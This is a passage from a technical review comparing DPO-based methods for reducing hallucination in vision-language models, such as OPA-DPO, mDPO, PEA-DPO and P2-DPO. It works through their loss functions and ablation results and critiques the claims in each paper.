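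TLRS-DPO still did well on text, scoring 67.5% on the maths test GSM8K, compared with 58.3% for DPO. On a smaller set of GSM8K problems, removing the token scores cut its 8.3-point gain over DPO by 5.6 points. A wrong number in a calculation is a kind of fine-grained error, but the model can check it from the text alone, whereas it needs the image to check which side an opacity is on.

*Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, by Gu, Wang and colleagues, rewards each token according to how much the model's prediction changes when the image is corrupted. The objection behind UE-DPO applies here too, since a detail that the model can't make out gets little reward.

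### Corrections the model would rarely write

Yang and colleagues argue that the main weakness lies in the pairs. A human or GPT-4V can write an excellent correction, but DPO learns little from it if the model would almost never have written that text itself. Their argument starts from the KL penalty in the objective that DPO solves:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)}$$

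If the reference model gives an answer a probability close to zero, the ratio and therefore the penalty become very large when the trained model gives that answer any noticeable probability. The penalty approaches infinity as the reference probability approaches zero, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the model can never learn such an answer.

Language models give every text some probability, so "never" is too strong. Suppose the reference model gives a correction a probability of e^−100 and β is 0.1. The solution to the DPO objective then gives the correction a probability of 1% if its score is about 9.5 points above the alternatives. That is possible, but under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that large means people would prefer the correction more than 99.99% of the time. The practical conclusion therefore holds for answers that differ greatly from the model's own.

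The model can also nearly stop learning from a pair while it would still almost never write the preferred answer, because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred, rewritten answer from −150 to −100 and leaves that of the rejected answer unchanged. With β at 0.1, the margin grows to 5 and the weight on the pair's gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.007.

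This problem arises less quickly with a one-word correction. If the model favours "right" over the correct "left" by 1,000 to 1, making the two equally likely changes the log-odds by 6.9, which gives a margin of 0.69. If the rest of the text adds nothing to the margin, the weight at that point is still 0.33. The argument therefore applies more strongly to rewritten answers than to very small corrections.

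OPA-DPO aims to make the model more likely to produce the corrected answers before DPO begins. The model answers 4,800 prompts, and GPT-4V corrects the errors with as few changes as possible. Yang and colleagues then fine-tune the model to imitate the corrected answers and a set of reference answers. The fine-tuned model is both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. Their ablations compare each stage alone with both together, here for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

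| Training | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| Preference training only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Both | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |

Adding the fine-tuning stage to preference training halved the hallucination rate on AMBER without lowering coverage, so the model didn't improve by naming fewer real objects. Fine-tuning alone also did surprisingly well and raised coverage slightly.

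The results give less clear support to the theory's prediction that fine-tuning makes DPO itself work better. If each stage removed a fixed share of the errors regardless of the other, combining them would give error rates of 15.1% on AMBER and 11.6% on Object HalBench. The measured rates were 11.6% and 13.0%, lower than expected on AMBER but higher on Object HalBench. The 13-billion-parameter model fits the theory more closely. The same calculation gives 18.5% and 20.1%, and the measured rates were lower on both tests, at 12.8% and 16.3%.

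Yang and colleagues also measured the average log-probability that the models assigned to 200 heavily revised answers. Plain DPO hardly changed it, while OPA-DPO raised it considerably. Most of the increase came from fine-tuning, which used 20 times DPO's learning rate, so larger update steps may explain part of the difference. A useful control would fine-tune the model on other correct answers for just as long before running DPO on the same corrections.

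Evidence from other methods is mixed. RLAIF-V did much worse with human-corrected answers than with the model's own answers, but rewording SENTINEL's sentences barely affected its hallucination rate. The caption score also fell when Long and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL with OPA-DPO.

The sentence weights in OPA-DPO mattered less than the fine-tuning. Removing the weights raised the AMBER rate from 11.6% to 12.6% and the Object HalBench rate from 13.0% to 17.0%.

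### Making the answer depend on the image

In *mDPO* (2024), Wang, Zhou and colleagues removed every image from the preference data and found that DPO performed about as well as before. The pairs were evidently teaching the model a good deal that had nothing to do with the images. Their remedy adds a second comparison, in which the answer stays the same and the image changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m')}\right)$$

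Here m′ is a damaged copy of the image. The text is identical on both sides, so the model can't lower this loss by learning which style people prefer. A third term, the anchor, discourages the model from lowering the preferred answer's probability during training.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, divide the problem in two. Across-image insensitivity means that the model's preference between two answers stays almost the same when key content disappears from the image. Within-image insensitivity means that even the right image doesn't help the model choose. In their example, a model mistakes a screwdriver for a toilet brush or a plunger. To define this, they split the preference into a part that exists without the image and a part that the image adds:

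$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,m)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}}_{\text{text}}+\underbrace{\Delta_m}_{\text{image}}$$

If a model favours "left" over "right" by 9 to 1 both with and without the image, the whole log-odds preference of 2.2 comes from the text, and Δ_m is zero. The two problems are connected, because if the damaged image gives almost no information about either answer, and the preference is no stronger with the original image, the original can't be adding much either.

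The formulas don't guarantee that Feng and colleagues' method reduces both forms of insensitivity, although they say it provably does. The ordinary response loss can widen the preference through the text part alone, which fits what Wang and colleagues saw when they removed the images. Similarly, the image loss can improve without the model learning to use the image to choose between responses. Suppose "The dog is on the left" has a log-probability of −5 with the original image and −15 with the damaged one, while "The dog is on the right" has −6 and −16. The original image raises the log-probability of each sentence by 10, which the image loss rewards, yet the model favours "left" by 1 with either image. It has learned that a clear image makes a sentence about a dog more likely, but not which side the dog is on.

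PEA-DPO makes 30 copies of each image, each with a random 9% masked, and uses the copy whose CLIP embedding differs most from the original's. This probably selects masks that hide important objects. CLIP represents position poorly, so this method is unlikely to find the region needed to answer a left/right question.

The version that Feng and colleagues tested drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over tokens and requires fixed margins. The image comparison requires a margin of 4.5 per token, so the original image must make the average token about 90 times as likely as the damaged image does. Hiding 9% of an image will rarely have such a large effect, so this loss probably stays active throughout training.

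For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object fell from 53.6% to 4.3%. AMBER coverage also fell, from 51.0% to 46.7%, a drop Feng and colleagues attribute to the model becoming slightly more conservative. For the 13B model, coverage fell by only one point.

Most of the improvement came from the response loss, which compares answers. Removing it raised the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 36% to 45%, while removing the image loss raised it only to 38%, a difference of two answers.

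### Which damaged image works?

Both CHiP and PEA-DPO were sensitive to the choice of damaged image. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better.

| Rejected image | CHiP: Object HalBench | CHiP: MMHal-Bench | PEA-DPO: false mentions on AMBER | PEA-DPO: MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image loss | 9.2 | 42.4 | 2.5 | 38 |
| The method's own choice | 4.9 | 39.6 | 1.9 | 36 |
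| Random crop | 5.8 | 40.6 | 2.1 | 42 |
| Rotated by 10 to 80 degrees | 7.8 | 43.8 | 2.6 | 46 |
| All black | 9.4 | 43.8 | 2.4 | 41 |
| 30% of blocks masked | – | – | 2.8 | 42 |
| A different photograph | 10.9 | 41.7 | – | – |

For CHiP, a black image or an unrelated photograph did no better on Object HalBench than leaving out the image loss. In PEA-DPO, every alternative to the method's own mask gave a higher hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench than using no image loss. Fu and colleagues explain that a very different image is too easy to distinguish, so the model doesn't need to use details. But with too little noise, the damaged image still supports the answer and the label becomes ambiguous.

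OPA-DPO also has an image loss. Without it, the 7B model got stuck repeating words or sentences in 15.7% of its AMBER descriptions, compared with 0.6% for the full method. On Object HalBench, removing the loss raised the share of object mentions that were false from 4.3% to 9.9%, but raised the share of descriptions with an invented object only from 13.0% to 14.7%. Repetition could explain this pattern, because repeating a false object adds false mentions without increasing the number of descriptions that contain one. Some of the benefit of the image loss may therefore come from preventing repetition.

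Noise, masks and crops remove evidence for the preferred answer without making it false. A mirrored image would be a more direct contrast for a sentence about left and right, because "left" would become wrong while the objects stayed the same. Kim and colleagues did something similar in their targeted medical pairs, using retrieved images that differed in the relevant detail.

### The dispute over minimally edited answers

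Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, object to the preference pairs that RLHF-V made popular, in which the preferred answer is a lightly corrected copy of the rejected one. They argue that because the two answers rest on nearly the same visual evidence, their gradients largely cancel in the parts of the model that handle images, so training affects the model's wording more than how it processes images.

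Their theorem puts this as an inequality. Let g(y) be the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the weights that depend most on the image. If an edit changes the answer by at most a distance ε, then

$$\|g(y_w)-g(y_l)\|\le L\,\varepsilon$$

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the text changes. A small edit therefore gives a small update. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with pairs in which the model writes the preferred answer from an enhanced image and the rejected one from a degraded image. They derive a lower limit on the update for those pairs.

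The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model's weights divide into a set that mainly handles vision and a set that mainly handles language.
- Whoever edits the answer adds no visual evidence.
- The gradient changes smoothly with the text, so a small edit can't change it much.
- Answers that depend more on the image have larger gradients in the vision weights. The appendix labels this an assumption, not a proven result.

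The assumption about the editor doesn't fit RLHF-V, whose annotators looked at the image. When an annotator changes "right" to "left", the new word adds information about the image.

Smoothness is also doubtful for these errors. Changing "right" to "left" alters only one word but reverses the meaning. As with the two X-ray reports, the gradient for the changed word isn't small when the model is uncertain, and the cancellation occurs mainly in the gradient for the words before it. The inequality still holds if L is very large, but then it doesn't show that the update is small.

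A larger gradient isn't necessarily better. Two freely written answers can produce a large update that mostly concerns style, and a higher learning rate can partly make up for a small update. The main argument for minimal edits is that they leave the model little to learn except the correction. Both the targeted medical pairs and FiRe-MPO used near-identical answers with good results, although neither experiment isolated the effect of small edits.

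Training on minimal edits teaches a model to avoid only the errors that someone has found, and it may lower the probability of both answers in a pair when they are very similar.

### What P2-DPO's results support

P2-DPO makes two kinds of preference pairs without human labels. For the first kind, it uses the model's attention to find the most relevant part of the image. The model then writes the preferred answer with an extra crop of that region and the rejected answer with the region partly erased. In the second kind, the rejected answer comes from a noisy image. A calibration loss also rewards the model when the enhanced image makes the preferred answer more likely. The filters check fluency and the gap between the two answers' probabilities, but nothing checks whether the preferred answer is true.

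The table compares P2-DPO with plain DPO on RLHF-V's corrections, for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

| Measure | Before | DPO on RLHF-V | P2-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 36.4% | 34.5% | 26.7% |
| AMBER, attribute F1 | 64.1 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| AMBER, relation F1 | 62.4 | 64.6 | 70.9 |
| HallusionBench, question-pair accuracy | 13.9% | 16.7% | 26.4% |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 62% | 60% | 56% |

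The HallusionBench result is the strongest evidence for P2-DPO, because question-pair accuracy depends on noticing changes to the image. The gains were smaller on newer models. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, question-pair accuracy was 31.9% before training, 35.0% after DPO and 36.7% after P2-DPO. The minimally edited pairs did slightly better on attributes.

The DPO baseline looks unusually weak. In the UE-DPO experiments, plain DPO on RLHF-V pairs lowered the same base model's AMBER rate to 22.9%, below P2-DPO's 26.7%. In CHiP's experiments with LLaVA-1.6, plain DPO on RLHF-V pairs raised question-pair accuracy from 15.8% to 22.2%, and CHiP's extra terms added only 1.3 points. Training on minimally edited pairs can evidently improve scores on a test that requires attention to the image.

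P2-DPO also combines its new pairs with a calibration loss. Without that loss, its AMBER rate was 33.1%, close to the 34.5% for DPO on RLHF-V, but its question-pair accuracy was still 23.6%. (For the full method, the ablation lists an AMBER rate of 29.3%, while the main results list 26.7%.) The new pairs may therefore help with questions about altered images but do little by themselves for descriptions.

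Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly the untrained model favoured the preferred answer in each pair. The score averaged −58.5 for RLHF-V pairs and was negative for 68.3% of them, while for the crop-based pairs it averaged 12.4 and was negative for only 8.5%. They take the negative scores as a sign that RLHF-V pairs are hard to learn from. But the score appears to be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. If so, the model already ranked over 90% of the crop-based pairs correctly and most RLHF-V pairs wrongly, which makes the RLHF-V pairs harder but also means they contain more for the model to learn.

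A fair test would start from one set of mistakes, for example 2,000 descriptions in which a model gets a side, a count or a colour wrong. One group of preference pairs would correct only the wrong words. For the other, the model would write a new answer from an enhanced image, and people would keep it only if it fixed the same mistake. Researchers would train a model on each group with the same DPO loss, tuning the learning rate separately. They would then test both models on new pairs of images that differ in one detail, giving credit only when a model describes both images correctly.

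The same experiment could repeat each training run without the images, as in Wang and colleagues' check. The training set would need equal numbers of "left" and "right" corrections, so that a general preference for one word couldn't help. If Zhang and colleagues are right, models trained on minimally edited pairs should do worse on the new images than models trained on rewritten answers, and removing the images from their training should make little difference. If minimal edits do teach the model to use the image, models trained on them should do at least as well as those trained on rewritten answers, and their advantage should disappear when the images are removed from training.
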